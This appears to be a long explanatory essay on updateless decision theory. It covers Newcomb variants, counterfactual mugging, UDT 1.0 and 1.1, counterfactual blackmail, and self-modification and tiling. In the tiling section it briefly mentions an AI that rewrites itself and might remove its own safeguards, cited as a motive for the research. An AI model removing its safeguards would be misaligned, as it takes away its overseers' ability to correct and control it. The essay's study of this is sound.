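When the predictor checks the response to a full box, the agent needs to leave the small box if the large one is full. The one-boxer and the conformist both do this and tie for first place. Their different responses to an empty box don't matter, because they never see one. If the predictor is wrong one time in a hundred, however, both sometimes find an empty box, and only the conformist then takes the $1,000. On average the conformist wins $990,010 and the one-boxer $990,000.

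When the predictor checks the response to an empty box, the rebel does best. The predictor predicts that a rebel who saw an empty large box would take it and leave the $1,000, so it fills the box. The rebel then sees $1,000,000 and takes both boxes. Both of the rebel's responses are the opposite of the conformist's. An updating agent is a two-boxer in both versions and wins $1,000 in each.

The rebel gets its million because of how it would respond to an empty box, which it will never see if the predictor is perfect. It can't safely ignore this zero-probability observation, because its response is the only reason the probability is zero. If it would instead take the $1,000 on seeing an empty box, the probability of an empty box would rise to one. The card game breaks the assumption that the payoff after one observation is independent of the response to another, while this version of Newcomb's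 problem breaks the assumption that the probabilities of the observations don't depend on the policy.

With a fallible predictor, the rebel sometimes has to carry out its planned response to an empty large box, which is to take only that box and get nothing. If the predictor is wrong 1% of the time, the rebel still wins $990,990 on average, while a two-boxer wins $11,000. The rebel wins more on average until the predictor's error rate reaches almost 50%.

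The predictor might also check what the agent would do on seeing the large box full and on seeing it empty, and fill it only if the agent would leave the small box behind in both cases. Then only an agent that one-boxes in both cases wins the million. What UDT recommends in the transparent Newcomb's problem therefore depends on what the predictor is predicting.

### What these cases have in common

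Demski and Garrabrant write that such examples seem to involve another part of the environment that behaves like the agent. This could be a very similar agent, or a good enough model or simulation of the agent. AlephNeil imagines a world with "telepathic robots", machines whose behaviour depends on what the agent would do in some situation, whether or not the agent ever gets there. Bob, who isn't telepathic, needs only a general understanding of Alice and the fact that she kept her card hidden. In each case, something outside the agent responds to what the agent would do and not only to what it does, unlike balls in an urn or the weather.

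Another well-known example is Parfit's hitchhiker, named after the philosopher Derek Parfit. A driver finds someone stranded in the desert and offers a lift to town in return for payment on arrival. The driver can tell whether the traveller will pay, and drives off if not. In AlephNeil's version, reaching town is worth 10, paying costs 1 and staying in the desert is worth 0. Once in town, a traveller who updates would refuse to pay, because the lift is already over and 10 is better than 9. The driver foresees this and leaves the traveller in the desert with 0. A traveller with a policy of paying gets the lift and ends up with 9.

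Within a single problem, an agent may have reason to update on one piece of evidence but not on another. Demski and colleagues show this with a variant of counterfactual mugging in which Omega asks for $10 after tails and may pay $100 after heads. The coin has an unknown bias, with every bias equally likely at the start, and the agent watches some demonstration flips before the one that counts. If Omega's reward after heads depends on what the agent would do after tails *having seen those same demonstration flips*, the agent should use the flips to estimate the bias. It should then refuse to pay if the probability of tails is above 10/11, as it would be after ten tails in ten flips, which put it at 11/12. If Omega instead pays the $100 with a probability equal to the agent's chance of paying averaged over every set of flips it might have seen, the agent should pay whatever the flips showed.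 The agent has the same prior in both versions, and it uses the demonstration flips only where Omega's calculation uses them too.

The cases also differ in who benefits. *Two Types of Updatelessness* separates "all-upside" cases, in which the agent itself gains by reasoning updatelessly in the situation it is in, from "mixed-upside" cases, in which other possible versions of the agent gain. The essay classes counterfactual mugging as mixed-upside and adds that the claim of a higher expected value there depends entirely on the agent's prior. The card game is also mixed-upside. An Alice who hides a Low card loses 25¢ to protect an Alice with a High card, who she knows does not exist. If she had thought from the start that High had a 10% probability, hiding both cards would cost her 1¢ on average and showing Low would cost 10¢. Hiding would still be better, but the size of the benefit changes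 with the prior.

One commenter on the essay replied that the gains go to other possible selves in both groups, but that in an all-upside case the agent's own situation would become impossible if it acted otherwise. This fits the transparent boxes when the predictor is perfect and checks the response to a full box. If an agent would take both boxes on seeing $1,000,000, the predictor leaves that box empty, so the agent never gets the chance to add the other $1,000 to the million. The outcome doesn't depend on a coin flip or a card draw, and an agent that would take only the full box always leaves with the million.

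### When information does harm

Free information can't make an updating agent worse off on average, as long as the condition for agreement holds. For the walker, opening the curtains raises the expected utility from 7 to 8.8. In general, an agent that has looked can still take the action it would have taken without looking, and it switches only after observations where another action is better. Each switch changes only that observation's term in the sum, so no term falls and the total can't fall either.

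If the terms depend on each other, improving one can worsen another by more. Suppose Alice has to decide before she looks at her card, and Bob knows this. Showing the card would cost her 50¢ on average and hiding it would cost 25¢, so she hides it. If she instead looks first and then updates, she shows Low cards and her average loss rises to 50¢, so she would pay up to 25¢ to avoid seeing her card.

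The transparent boxes cost an EDT agent much more. It wins $1,000,000 when it can't see into the large box and $1,000 when it can, so it would pay up to $999,000 to have somebody cover the box before the predictor made its prediction. A CDT agent takes both boxes in either case, so it loses nothing by looking.

Galanis (2021) connects these results to dynamic consistency. In single-agent problems, information never has negative value if and only if the agent satisfies one direction of dynamic consistency. An agent that wants to avoid free information expects to use it in a way it would now reject.

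For an ideal updateless agent, information adds policies to choose from and removes none. Any choice it could make without looking is still available as a policy of doing the same thing whatever it sees. The best policy in the larger set must be at least as good as the best one in the smaller set. The following table compares the two kinds of agent, with an EDT agent as the updating agent in Newcomb's problem:

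| Problem | Either agent, without looking | Updating agent, after looking | Updateless agent, after looking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Umbrella | 7.0 | 8.8 | 8.8 |
| Urn | −10 | −7.98 | −7.98 |
| Card game | −25¢ | −50¢ | −25¢ |
| Newcomb, full box checked | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Newcomb, empty box checked | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

An updateless Alice gains nothing from seeing the card, since she hides it either way. The rebel can safely take both boxes once it sees that the large one is full, so seeing the contents is worth $1,000 to it.

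The guarantee depends on other people responding to the agent's actual policy. Suppose Alice is updateless and would otherwise hide her card whether it was High or Low, but Bob assumes that anyone who looks at their card updates and will show a Low one. When he learns that she has looked, he takes a hidden card to be High. Hiding a Low card would now cost her a dollar without reducing her loss when the card is High, so her best policy is to show it. She loses 50¢ on average, compared with 25¢ if she hadn't looked and Bob knew that.

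## Why choose a whole policy rather than one action at a time?

The best results in the card game and the transparent boxes came from comparing complete policies, but Dai's first algorithm, UDT 1.0, picks only its response to the current observation. It uses its "mathematical intuition", M, to estimate its responses to other observations. Dai had assumed that these separate choices would together form the best policy, because each takes account of its logical effects on the others, but in February 2010 he found a case in which they don't.

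### An agent that fails to coordinate with itself

Omega copies an agent and numbers the copies 1 and 2. Each copy learns its own number and must choose option A or option B without communicating with the other copy. Each gets $10 if they choose different options and nothing if they choose the same one.

Copy 1 runs UDT 1.0 and works out what would follow if S returned A on input "1". It might conclude that S would also return A on input "2". By symmetry, returning B would also produce a match, so both options are worth nothing. Or it might conclude that S would return the opposite letter on input "2". Then A and B are each worth $10, and copy 1 may as well choose A. But copy 2 reasons the same way and also chooses A, so they get nothing.

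One reader replied that UDT 1.0 wins with a suitable M, such as one that simply predicts that copy 1 will choose A and copy 2 will choose B. Another called this cheating, because M is meant to be a general method for estimating what programs do, and someone who picks an M because it gives the right answer here has solved the problem by hand.

A second example quantifies the failure. The agent sees how a coin has landed and chooses between $10 and $20. The experimenter also simulates what the agent would have chosen had the coin landed the other way, and pays nothing if the two choices differ. The agent knows all this. The agent should obviously choose $20 however the coin lands.

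Suppose the coin lands heads, and the agent gives probability *r* to its picking $10 after tails. Picking $10 now is worth 10*r*, because it pays only if the agent also picks $10 after tails. Picking $20 is worth 20(1 − *r*) by the same reasoning. The agent picks $10 whenever 10*r* exceeds 20(1 − *r*), or equivalently when *r* exceeds 2/3. At *r* = 0.8, the two options are worth $8 and $4. The agent uses the prior throughout, so each side of the coin keeps its weight of one half, but the weights make no difference because both sides give the same payoff.

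If the agent is equally pessimistic about its response to heads, it also picks $10 after tails. Its pessimism is then accurate, and it gets $10 when it could have had $20. These choices form what game theory calls a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player can do better by changing only their own. The players here are the agent after heads and the agent after tails, and they settle on the worse of two equilibria even though they want exactly the same thing.

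The agent would do better if it thought its two responses were linked. Let *c* be the probability it gives to their being bound to match, and suppose that otherwise it will pick $10 after tails. Picking $10 then always produces a match and is worth $10, while picking $20 is worth 20*c* dollars, so the agent picks $20 when *c* is above one half. But believing in the link doesn't help Omega's two copies, because they need to give different responses. No fixed assumption about how similar an agent's responses are will therefore repair UDT 1.0 in both problems.

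Demski and colleagues describe a version with no simulation. An agent presses a red or a green button, loses its memory of doing so, learns that this is its second try, and presses again. Two greens earn $10, two reds earn $5, and a mixture earns nothing. UDT 1.0 can press red on one try if it expects to press red on the other. But if nobody tells the agent which try it is on, it makes the same observation both times, so a single response covers both tries and UDT 1.0 presses green. The flaw appears only when the agent has to coordinate its responses to different observations.

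Counterfactual mugging doesn't reveal the flaw, since only the response to tails matters. In the card game, hiding either card is never worse for Alice on average than showing it, whatever she would do with the other. UDT 1.0 therefore hides each card as long as it gives some probability to hiding the other.

### Searching over policies

Dai's repair, UDT 1.1, chooses all the responses together. In the notation used for UDT 1.0, with S = π meaning that the agent's algorithm carries out policy π, the rule is:

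choose the π that maximises Σ Pr(*w* | S = π) × U(*w*), then return π(*o*).

UDT 1.1 takes a complete set of responses as given, which leaves no *r* to estimate. For the coin, it compares four policies:

| Choice after heads | Choice after tails | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | $10 | $10 |
| $10 | $20 | $0 |
| $20 | $10 | $0 |
| $20 | $20 | $20 |

It takes $20 every time, however pessimistic UDT 1.0 would have been.

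Omega's copies also have four policies to compare. Two tie for best: A for copy 1 and B for copy 2, or the reverse. The copies must break the tie in the same way. If both choose the policy that comes first alphabetically, copy 1 returns A, copy 2 returns B, and each gets $10. If each tossed its own coin to choose between the tied policies, they would return the same letter half the time.

McAllister states UDT 1.1 as a search over input-output mappings. The designer specifies a set of mappings that the algorithm might, for all it knows, be carrying out. Each mapping *f* assigns an output to every possible input. The value of a mapping is

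EU(*f*) = Σ M(*f*, E) × U(E),

where the sum runs over every combination E of histories for the world-programs. M(*f*, E) is the probability that the programs would have those histories if the algorithm carried out *f*. The algorithm finds the best mapping, *f*\*, and returns *f*\*(X) when it receives the input X.

M no longer depends on which input has arrived, so the algorithm could do the whole calculation before receiving any input. If it stores *f*\*, it never has to calculate an expected utility again.

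A critic on LessWrong thought that this gave the agent too much authority over its other selves. UDT 1.1 lets copy 1 reason as if it also controlled copy 2, which is reasonable when both want the same thing. But suppose copy 1 will die if the letters match and copy 2 will die if they differ. The critic said he would then choose at random, so that the other copy couldn't take advantage of him. The reply was that the algorithm can store its input unread, choose a mapping, and only then read the input. If reading the number will change what the agent wants, the agent has even more reason to choose the mapping first. The two eventually agreed that an "input" is only what the agent has not yet processed. Anything it has already processed is part of the agent making the choice, and may have shaped its probabilities and values.

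Dai claimed only that the repair works when every copy has the same source code and the same preferences. He took the example as a bad sign for the harder case of agents with different preferences. If logical connections between choices can't guarantee a good result for an agent and its copy, they are unlikely to guarantee a fair one for agents who want different things.

### Counterfactual blackmail

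Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein give a more general argument for choosing policies in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*. In their example, an artificial agent has grown rich on the stock market. A researcher has obtained its source code and can predict perfectly what it will do. The researcher has written a virus that would crash the market, costing the agent and the researcher at least $150 million each. Once released, the virus stays dormant for a day, and the agent can stop it only by sending the researcher $100 million. The researcher is cautious and will release the virus only if the agent is going to pay.

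A CDT agent that finds the virus already released compares losing $100 million with losing $150 million, and pays. The researcher foresees this and releases the virus. An agent with a policy of refusing would have lost nothing, because the researcher would not have released it.

| Policy on finding the virus | Does the researcher release it? | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | Yes | $100 million |
| Refuse | No | $0 |

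Soares and Fallenstein conclude that agents that select a policy outperform agents that condition on what they have observed whenever the two methods lead to different actions. This is because an agent that selects policies can always choose to act as an updating agent would, while an updating agent can't always act on the best policy. They credit the philosopher David Gauthier with advocating the choice of global policies in 1994.

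The argument is sound if performance means expected utility under the prior, but it doesn't show that this is the right measure for an agent already looking at the virus. Whether refusing is the better policy also depends on the researcher's caution. Suppose the researcher has probability *e* of releasing the virus without checking what the agent would do, and the loss is exactly $150 million. Refusing then costs $150*e* million on average, while paying still costs $100 million, so refusing is better only if *e* is below 2/3.

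A version of CDT that selects policies refuses to pay here. But it pays in a variant that Soares and Fallenstein call retro blackmail, where the researcher predicts the agent from a copy of its original source code, and the agent has had a chance to modify itself since the researcher obtained the copy. Its decision today can't change the old copy, so the agent treats the researcher's prediction as already settled. To refuse, the agent has to recognise that it and the old copy are running the same reasoning and will reach the same conclusion. Soares and Fallenstein describe this as the second of two ideas in UDT, separate from policy selection.

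### Not updating, and working out what a policy affects

The first idea is about which probabilities an agent uses to judge its options, and the second is about what the agent counts as an effect of choosing an option. People often treat them as one idea because UDT and functional decision theory (FDT) adopt both. Matt MacDermott, Tom Everitt and Francesco Belardinelli separate them in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*.

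A causal graph has a node for each variable, with arrows from causes to effects. In a mechanised graph, each variable has a second node for whatever determines how it behaves. For the agent's decision, this second node is the decision rule, which is the same as the agent's policy when the problem has only one decision.

The classification has three ways of calculating the effects of a choice. An evidential theory conditions on the choice, using ordinary conditional probability. A causal theory intervenes on the choice in a causal graph by setting its value, removing the arrows that lead into it, and following the arrows that lead out. A functional theory also intervenes, but its graph treats an algorithm's output as a cause of everything computed from that algorithm, wherever and whenever the computation takes place.

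Each of these has an updating and an updateless form, which makes six theories. In the updating form, the agent takes the observation as given and chooses an action, while in the updateless form it chooses a decision rule without taking the observation as given. In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem below, the predictor checks how the agent would respond to seeing a full box.

| Theory | Newcomb's problem | Transparent boxes | Prisoner's dilemma with a twin |
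|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | One box | Two boxes | Cooperate |
| CDT | Two boxes | Two boxes | Defect |
| Updating FDT | One box | Two boxes | Cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | One box | One box | Cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | One box | One box | Defect |
| FDT | One box | One box | Cooperate |

A theory's choice with transparent boxes depends only on whether the theory updates. CDT defects against its twin with or without updating, because that choice depends only on how a theory calculates effects.

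Updateless CDT can consistently take one box in Newcomb's problem and defect against its twin, because in its causal model the agent's decision rule affects the prediction but not the twin's choice. Ordinary CDT takes both boxes because it considers changing only the *action*, which leaves the rule and the prediction as they were. Updateless CDT considers changing the *rule*, which changes the prediction too. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, the rule of taking one box is worth $990,000 on average, and the rule of taking both is worth $11,000.

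The agent and its twin run the same source code, so the causal graph has an arrow from the code to each agent's rule but none from one rule to the other. When updateless CDT sets its own rule to "cooperate", it cuts the arrow from the code to that rule and leaves the twin's rule unchanged. Soares and Fallenstein use payoffs of 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. If the twin cooperates with probability *p*, cooperating is worth 2*p* and defecting is worth 3*p* + (1 − *p*) = 2*p* + 1, so defecting is better by 1 for every value of *p*. FDT intervenes on how the code behaves in both agents, so it compares 2 for mutual cooperation with 1 for mutual defection, and cooperates.

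In both of these problems, the agent sees nothing informative before it chooses, so it has no observation to ignore. Updateless CDT takes one box in the ordinary Newcomb's problem because it chooses a whole policy rather than a single action. When the boxes are transparent, it also has to stop taking what it sees as given.

Choosing a policy isn't enough to make an agent updateless. After the coin lands tails in counterfactual mugging, an agent could compare the complete policies of paying and refusing while giving heads a probability of zero, and it would still refuse. MacDermott and colleagues therefore prefer the word "updatelessness" to "policy selection". UDT 1.0, by contrast, is updateless but chooses one response at a time.

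MacDermott and colleagues note that FDT as Yudkowsky and Soares published it, like UDT 1.0, selects only the output for the current observation, and they warn readers not to mistake this for updating. For simplicity, their own table treats FDT as choosing the whole policy. The published theory doesn't update, but it leaves the agent to estimate its responses to other observations, and UDT 1.0 can settle for $10 because it does the same.

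Dai's theory is harder to place among the six. He meant it to be evidential, but MacDermott and colleagues think its account of what depends on the agent's choice is closer to FDT's. The functional theories have a serious gap, because nobody can say how an agent would find out, even in principle, what would happen if an algorithm returned a different output from the one it does return. Updateless EDT needs only ordinary correlations and gives the same answers as FDT in all three problems. MacDermott and colleagues think it is probably an adequate substitute, since the two seem to give different answers only on problems that philosophers suspect are badly defined.

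### The number of policies

UDT 1.1 avoids coordination failures by comparing every policy. The number of policies is the number of actions raised to the power of the number of possible observations. Suppose the walker checks some yes-or-no facts before deciding about the umbrella, such as whether it is raining, whether it is windy and whether the bus is running. Each extra fact doubles the number of possible observations, which squares the number of policies.

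| Yes-or-no facts | Possible observations | Policies with two actions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 16 |
| 3 | 8 | 256 |
| 5 | 32 | about 4.3 billion |
| 10 | 1,024 | about 1.8 × 10³⁰⁸ |

With ten facts and one umbrella, there are already far more policies than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe, so no computer could work through the policies one by one.

The walker doesn't need to compare whole policies, because their responses don't affect one another. They can treat each of the 1,024 observations as a separate choice between two actions and make only the choice that comes up. That shortcut fails when a predictor responds to the whole policy. In the worst case, the predictor assigns every policy an unrelated payoff, and even a list of the payoffs would be too long to store. UDT 1.1 is only practical if the problem has structure that makes most of the comparisons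 unnecessary.

An agent can use less computation by starting from a guess about its own policy and improving it one response at a time. *UDT1.01*, a ten-part series by an author who writes as Diffractor, develops an approach of this kind for agents with limited computing power. Small improvements can lead to a policy that no single change would improve, even though a better policy exists. In the coin example, an agent that starts by picking $10 on each side with a probability above 2/3 gains by raising that probability further and ends up at $10, while an agent that starts below 2/3 ends up at $20. The result now depends on the starting guess, as it depended on *r* in UDT 1.0.

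An agent couldn't settle everything in advance even if it were willing to fill in a table of any length. To fill in the table, it has to estimate how well each policy would do, and it learns these estimates by calculating. Its choice depends on them just as it depends on the weather, but the table has no rows for them. If the agent adds a row for each possible result of its calculations, the table becomes much larger, and filling it in takes further calculations with results of their own. At some point the agent has to respond to a result without having planned the response.

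Demski and colleagues think it is unrealistic to build a capable agent by fixing all its responses in one large computation, because the agent will have to think again when it meets a new situation. They therefore find UDT 1.0 the more promising basis for a theory of how an agent could trust its own later decisions, although it needs an extra assumption that the agent's separate choices will fit together.

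## Can an agent that updates get the same results another way?

Before Omega tosses its coin, an updating agent can see that it would do better with a policy of paying. If it could ensure that it would pay, it could gain the $4,950 on average and still update as usual. It could bind itself in advance, rewrite its own decision procedure, or become unsure whether it is the real agent or the copy that Omega runs to make its prediction.

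### Binding oneself in time

Suppose Omega scans the agent at noon and bases its prediction on the scan. Omega tosses the coin at one o'clock and announces the result at two. A friend offers to hold a large deposit, which the agent will forfeit if it refuses Omega's request.

At eleven o'clock a CDT agent accepts the offer because the deposit will make it pay after tails, the scan will reveal this, and Omega will predict payment. At half past twelve the same agent declines because Omega has already made its prediction. If *s* is the probability that Omega predicted payment, the agent expects 0.5 × *s* × $10,000 from the heads branch with or without the deposit. The deposit would only make it lose $100 after tails, an expected loss of $50.

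An EDT agent still accepts at half past twelve, because accepting is strong evidence of what Omega found in the scan. Once the agent learns that the coin landed tails, this evidence gives it no reason to accept.

| When the friend makes the offer | Value to a CDT agent | Value to an EDT agent |
|---|---|---|
| Before the scan | +$4,950 | +$4,950 |
| After the scan, before the result | −$50 | +$4,950 |
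| After tails | −$100 | −$100 |

The EDT figure in the middle row assumes that Omega foresaw how the agent would respond to the friend. If Omega did not expect the offer, accepting it might reveal little about the prediction. Even a little would be enough, though, because the threshold is one percentage point, as it is for a fallible Omega.

People can bind themselves in many ways. In *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, Armstrong (2017) mentions putting money in escrow, making a public commitment, and being tied to the mast, as Odysseus was to get past the sirens. An agent with access to its own motives could bind itself by changing them. Armstrong adds that a commitment binds only a later self that remembers it and has the same preferences.

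None of this helps the agent in Nesov's puzzle, which first hears of the game after the coin has landed. An agent that has prepared for Omega may still be unprepared for Alice's card game, because it can't sign a contract for a situation it hasn't imagined.

An agent that updates could replace a long list of contracts with one general promise to do whatever it would have wanted to commit to, had it thought of the situation beforehand. Demski and colleagues describe UDT informally in almost the same terms. To keep the promise, the agent has to set aside what it has learned since making it and work out which policy looked best under the probabilities it had then. It still has to reason updatelessly, because this is the calculation UDT makes, starting from the day of the promise.

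### What an updating agent would turn itself into

An agent that can edit its own source code can replace its decision procedure with one that pays, without needing a friend to hold a deposit. According to a comment on *In defense of anthropically updating EDT*, one reason to prefer this to fixing particular actions in advance is that the later self may have more computing power and be better placed to find the best decision. The comment recommends that such an agent make itself updateless and also drop any special concern for its own place in the world, so that the later self can rethink its decisions without acting against the earlier self's preferences.

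On LessWrong, people call the result "son of CDT" or "son of EDT", depending on which theory the agent followed when it made the change. These successors differ from an agent that was updateless from the start. Suppose an agent rewrites itself on Tuesday, and on Wednesday Omega announces tails and asks for $100.

| What happened before the request | Son of CDT | Son of EDT | Updateless from the start |
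|---|---|---|---|
| Scan and toss both on Wednesday | Pays | Pays | Pays |
| Scan on Monday, toss on Wednesday | Refuses | Pays | Pays |
| Scan and toss on Monday, agent learned of tails that day | Refuses | Refuses | Pays |

The CDT agent chooses its successor by asking what each possible rewrite would cause from Tuesday onwards. A rewrite can affect a scan on Wednesday but not one on Monday, so the successor pays only if Omega scanned it after the change. The successor also defects against a twin that separated from the agent before Tuesday, because the rewrite had no effect on the twin.

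It makes no difference to the EDT agent that the scan is in the past, but the agent has updated on everything it knew by Tuesday. If it already knew that the coin had landed tails, it expected that a successor that would pay for that coin would end up $100 poorer than one that would refuse, so it built a successor that will refuse and never reconsider. The same happens if strong but incomplete evidence had lowered the agent's probability of heads below 1/101 by Tuesday.

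In effect, the successor is an updateless agent whose prior is its predecessor's beliefs at the moment of the change. The son of CDT also inherits a causal view of everything that happened before then. Whether it pays Omega can therefore depend on when its predecessor made the change, which looks arbitrary if paying is the right answer in all three rows. But someone who thinks it rational to refuse once the coin is known to have landed tails will not object to the last row. On that view, an agent should safeguard its future decisions but has no reason to pay on bets it already knows it has lost.

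The comment also argues that most agents in the universe will descend from ones that made this change, or will have been updateless from their creation. Even if this correctly predicts which agents will exist, it doesn't show whether the first agent to make the change was right to update until then. The descendants would also keep whatever their ancestors had learned before the change.

A theory that tells its followers to replace it is at least awkward. Does UDT do any better?

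### Would an updateless agent rewrite itself?

An agent's design "tiles" if the agent doesn't want to change it, by analogy with a pattern that repeats across a floor. Demski and colleagues want to know which designs tile because an AI that wanted to rewrite itself might remove its own safeguards. They prove one basic theorem for each version of UDT.

Their model treats self-modification as an ordinary action that fixes what the agent will do after certain later observations. Each such action has a counterpart that looks the same from outside but leaves the agent unmodified. For example, a robot could rewire its circuits with a soldering iron, or only pretend to. Any policy that includes self-modification therefore has an "effective" version, in which the agent pretends to make each change and then behaves as if it had made it.

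The first theorem assumes fairness, meaning that two policies with the same effective behaviour have the same expected utility. An agent may lose utility for walking east, since it could walk another way, but not for being written in C++ instead of Python. Some such assumption is unavoidable, because any agent would have a reason to rewrite itself in a world that rewarded doing so. The assumption also excludes some ordinary reasons for self-modification, such as using less electricity to run the same policy.

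Under this assumption, UDT 1.1 never strictly prefers a policy that involves rewriting itself. The proof is short:

1. Take any policy that includes self-modification, such as "rewire myself on Monday so that I pay Omega after tails".
2. Write down its effective version, "pretend to rewire myself on Monday, and pay Omega after tails".
3. By fairness, the two have the same expected utility, which here is $4,950.
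4. The effective version is itself a policy, so UDT 1.1 already has it on the list of policies to compare. The rewiring therefore can't beat the best policy without rewiring.

The theorem allows ties, so the agent might still rewrite itself if it had no preference either way.

The proof fails at the fourth step for an EDT agent. Before the toss, this agent would like to pretend to rewire itself and then pay, but it can't carry out that plan because it chooses again after seeing tails and will refuse. It can get the better policy only by actually rewiring itself.

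UDT 1.0 also chooses again at each observation, though it always uses its prior. Its failure to coordinate its own responses could give it a reason to turn itself into UDT 1.1. Demski and colleagues therefore add a coordination assumption. If some complete policy is at least as good as the one the agent follows, then each action in that policy, judged singly as UDT 1.0 judges actions, must look at least as good as the agent's actual action. This rules out the case in which UDT 1.0 settled for $10 instead of $20.

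Under both assumptions, UDT 1.0 never strictly prefers a self-modifying action. Suppose it did after some observation. Fairness implies that the effective version of its policy would be equally good overall. Coordination then implies that the harmless action in that version would look at least as good as the self-modifying one, so the agent couldn't strictly prefer to self-modify.

Demski and colleagues find neither result satisfying. UDT 1.1 picks everything in one maximisation, so no earlier decision-maker has to trust a later one. They want a result that respects what Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff called the Vingean Principle. Under this principle, an agent that can't predict its successor's actions should still be able to trust it by reasoning about what kind of successor it is. The second theorem comes closer, but they say the coordination assumption "plays too large a role". That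 assumption amounts to supposing that the agent believes its own decisions are good, which is most of what they set out to prove.

Demski and colleagues offer a third theorem, in which UDT 1.0 knows that its later action will come from the UDT 1.0 rule but not which action it will be. This fits the principle better but requires two demanding conditions. Each self-modification may change the response to only one observation. The agent must also value its later choice as accurately as if it knew what the choice would be, which they compare to knowing how good your next chess move is before you have found it. They present all of these results as sketches.

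So UDT 1.1 has an advantage over CDT and EDT here, within a model where thinking takes no time or resources and only behaviour matters. For an agent that has to work out its decisions as it goes, the theorems assume much of the self-trust they were meant to explain.

### Perhaps the agent is the simulation

An agent that has never made a commitment or edited its code might still find a reason to pay. Suppose that when the coin lands heads, Omega makes its prediction by running a detailed simulation of the agent. The simulated agent hears that the coin landed tails and that Omega wants $100, exactly as the real agent does after tails. An agent that hears this can't tell whether it is real or simulated.

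Let *r* be the probability it gives to being the simulation. If it is, paying causes Omega to give the real agent $10,000. If it isn't, paying costs $100. A CDT agent therefore values paying at

*r* × 10,000 − (1 − *r*) × 100,

which, as with the blurred glimpse of the coin, is positive when the probability of heads, here *r*, is above 1/101. Heads and tails were equally likely, and each produces one agent with this experience, so *r* = 1/2 is a natural choice. Paying is then worth $4,950, the same as before the toss.

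Omega might instead run the simulation before the toss, regardless of how the coin will land. The agent could then be the simulation before heads, the simulation before tails, or the real agent after tails. If it gives each possibility a probability of one third, the expected value of paying is (10,000 + 0 − 100)/3 = $3,300, so the CDT agent still pays.

The agent has updated on everything it has seen. It pays because it might be in Omega's simulation, so what it has seen doesn't rule out heads. This reasoning works only if the simulation is detailed enough to have the agent's experiences, or if the agent is at least unsure whether it is. If Omega instead proves a theorem about the agent's source code or relies on a rough psychological profile, there is no simulated copy that the agent could be. Bob in the card game understands Alice's reasoning without running a copy of her, so an Alice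 with a Low card has no reason to wonder whether she is a simulation in Bob's mind.

The argument also requires that Omega may tell its simulations something false. In Nesov's puzzle, everyone knows that Omega tells the truth, and it has said that the coin landed tails. But a simulated agent hears the same words when the real coin has landed heads. If the agent can trust the announcement whether or not it is simulated, then *r* is zero and an updating agent refuses.

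A simulated agent must also care about the real agent's money. If it pays, it will never spend the $10,000, which goes to the real agent, and the simulation may end a moment later. If the agent wants money for a charity, this doesn't matter, because the donation is worth the same whoever makes it. If it cares only about itself, its reason to pay depends on whether "itself" includes the agent outside the simulation. Armstrong points out that identical agents can have different preferences when they state those preferences with a pronoun, as when two agents each think "everything to me!"

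An updateless agent needs only the prior and the fact that Omega's prediction depends on its policy, so it doesn't have to make any of these assumptions about simulations.

An agent that is unsure which copy it is can be too willing to pay. Suppose the reward is only $50, so paying after tails is worth 0.5 × 50 − 0.5 × 100 = −$25 before the toss. Suppose also that Omega runs nine simulations after heads instead of one. An agent that considers itself equally likely to be any of the ten who hear the request gives heads a probability of 0.9. If it also reasons as an EDT agent, treating its choice as settling what all the others do, it values paying at 0.9 × 50 − 0.1 × 100 = +$35. The eight extra simulations make paying look worthwhile, though it still loses $25 on average.

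### The green rooms

Yudkowsky posed a problem in 2009 that isolates this mistake. An experimenter makes twenty copies of a person and tosses a coin. If the coin lands heads, 18 copies wake up in green rooms and 2 in red rooms. If it lands tails, the numbers are reversed. The copies can't communicate, and each cares equally about all twenty.

The experimenter asks every copy in a green room whether to accept a bet. If they all say yes, each of them gains $1 and each copy in a red room loses $3. Together, the copies gain $12 after heads (18 − 6) and lose $52 after tails (2 − 54).

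A copy that wakes up in a green room updates its probability of heads from 0.5 to 0.9, because green is nine times as likely after heads as after tails.

| | Total if all say yes | Probability before waking | Probability after seeing green |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | +$12 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Tails | −$52 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| **Expected total** | | **−$20** | **+$5.60** |

Before the experiment, the person wants every copy to say no. Once awake, every copy in a green room calculates that saying yes is worth $5.60. Somebody is always in a green room, so if the copies act on this calculation, they always accept the bet and lose $20 on average.

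The conflict also arises in Yudkowsky's version where the agent cares only about paperclips, so generosity towards the other copies isn't the cause. In that version, a unanimous yes creates one paperclip after heads and destroys three after tails. Its expected value is −1 paperclip before the agent wakes and +0.6 after it sees green.

Copying isn't the cause either, because the numbers are the same without it. Another LessWrong user, Psy-Kosh, replaced the copies with twenty ordinary people who each draw a marble from a bucket. The bucket holds either 18 green marbles and 2 red ones or the reverse, and the experimenter puts the question to everyone who drew green. The people can meet beforehand to agree on a plan.

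### Where the double counting happens

The probability of 0.9 already reflects that heads puts nine times as many copies in green rooms. An EDT agent then treats its answer as determining the answers of all those copies, so it attributes the whole $12 or the whole −$52 to its own answer. Each step makes sense separately, but together they count the number of copies twice.

The updated probability of 0.9 is right for one copy changing its answer while the rest keep theirs. Suppose nineteen copies will say yes if they wake up in green rooms, but the twentieth resolves to say no. The twentieth then cancels the bet in 90% of heads cases and only 10% of tails cases, so it mostly cancels winning bets. Even by the original probabilities, the group's expected result is 0.5 × 0.1 × 12 − 0.5 × 0.9 × 52 = −$22.80, which is worse than the −$20 it would expect if all twenty said yes. If all twenty resolve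 to say no, however, they lose nothing, and an EDT agent expects all the copies to change their answers together.

This also means CDT isn't safe here. If CDT agents each expect the others to say yes, they will all say yes and accept a bad bet, and none of them can improve the outcome by acting alone.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested to Yudkowsky that the copies might divide the responsibility. After heads, each copy in a green room is one of 18 who jointly make the decision, and after tails it is one of two. Saying yes is then worth 0.9 × 12/18 − 0.1 × 52/2 = −$2, which has the right sign because the division removes the second count. The second count also disappears if the experimenter picks one green-room copy at random to decide for everyone. A copy in a green room has a 1/18 chance of being picked after heads and a 1/2 chance after tails, which exactly offsets the nine-to-one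 odds. The chosen copy should therefore put heads back at 0.5 and say no.

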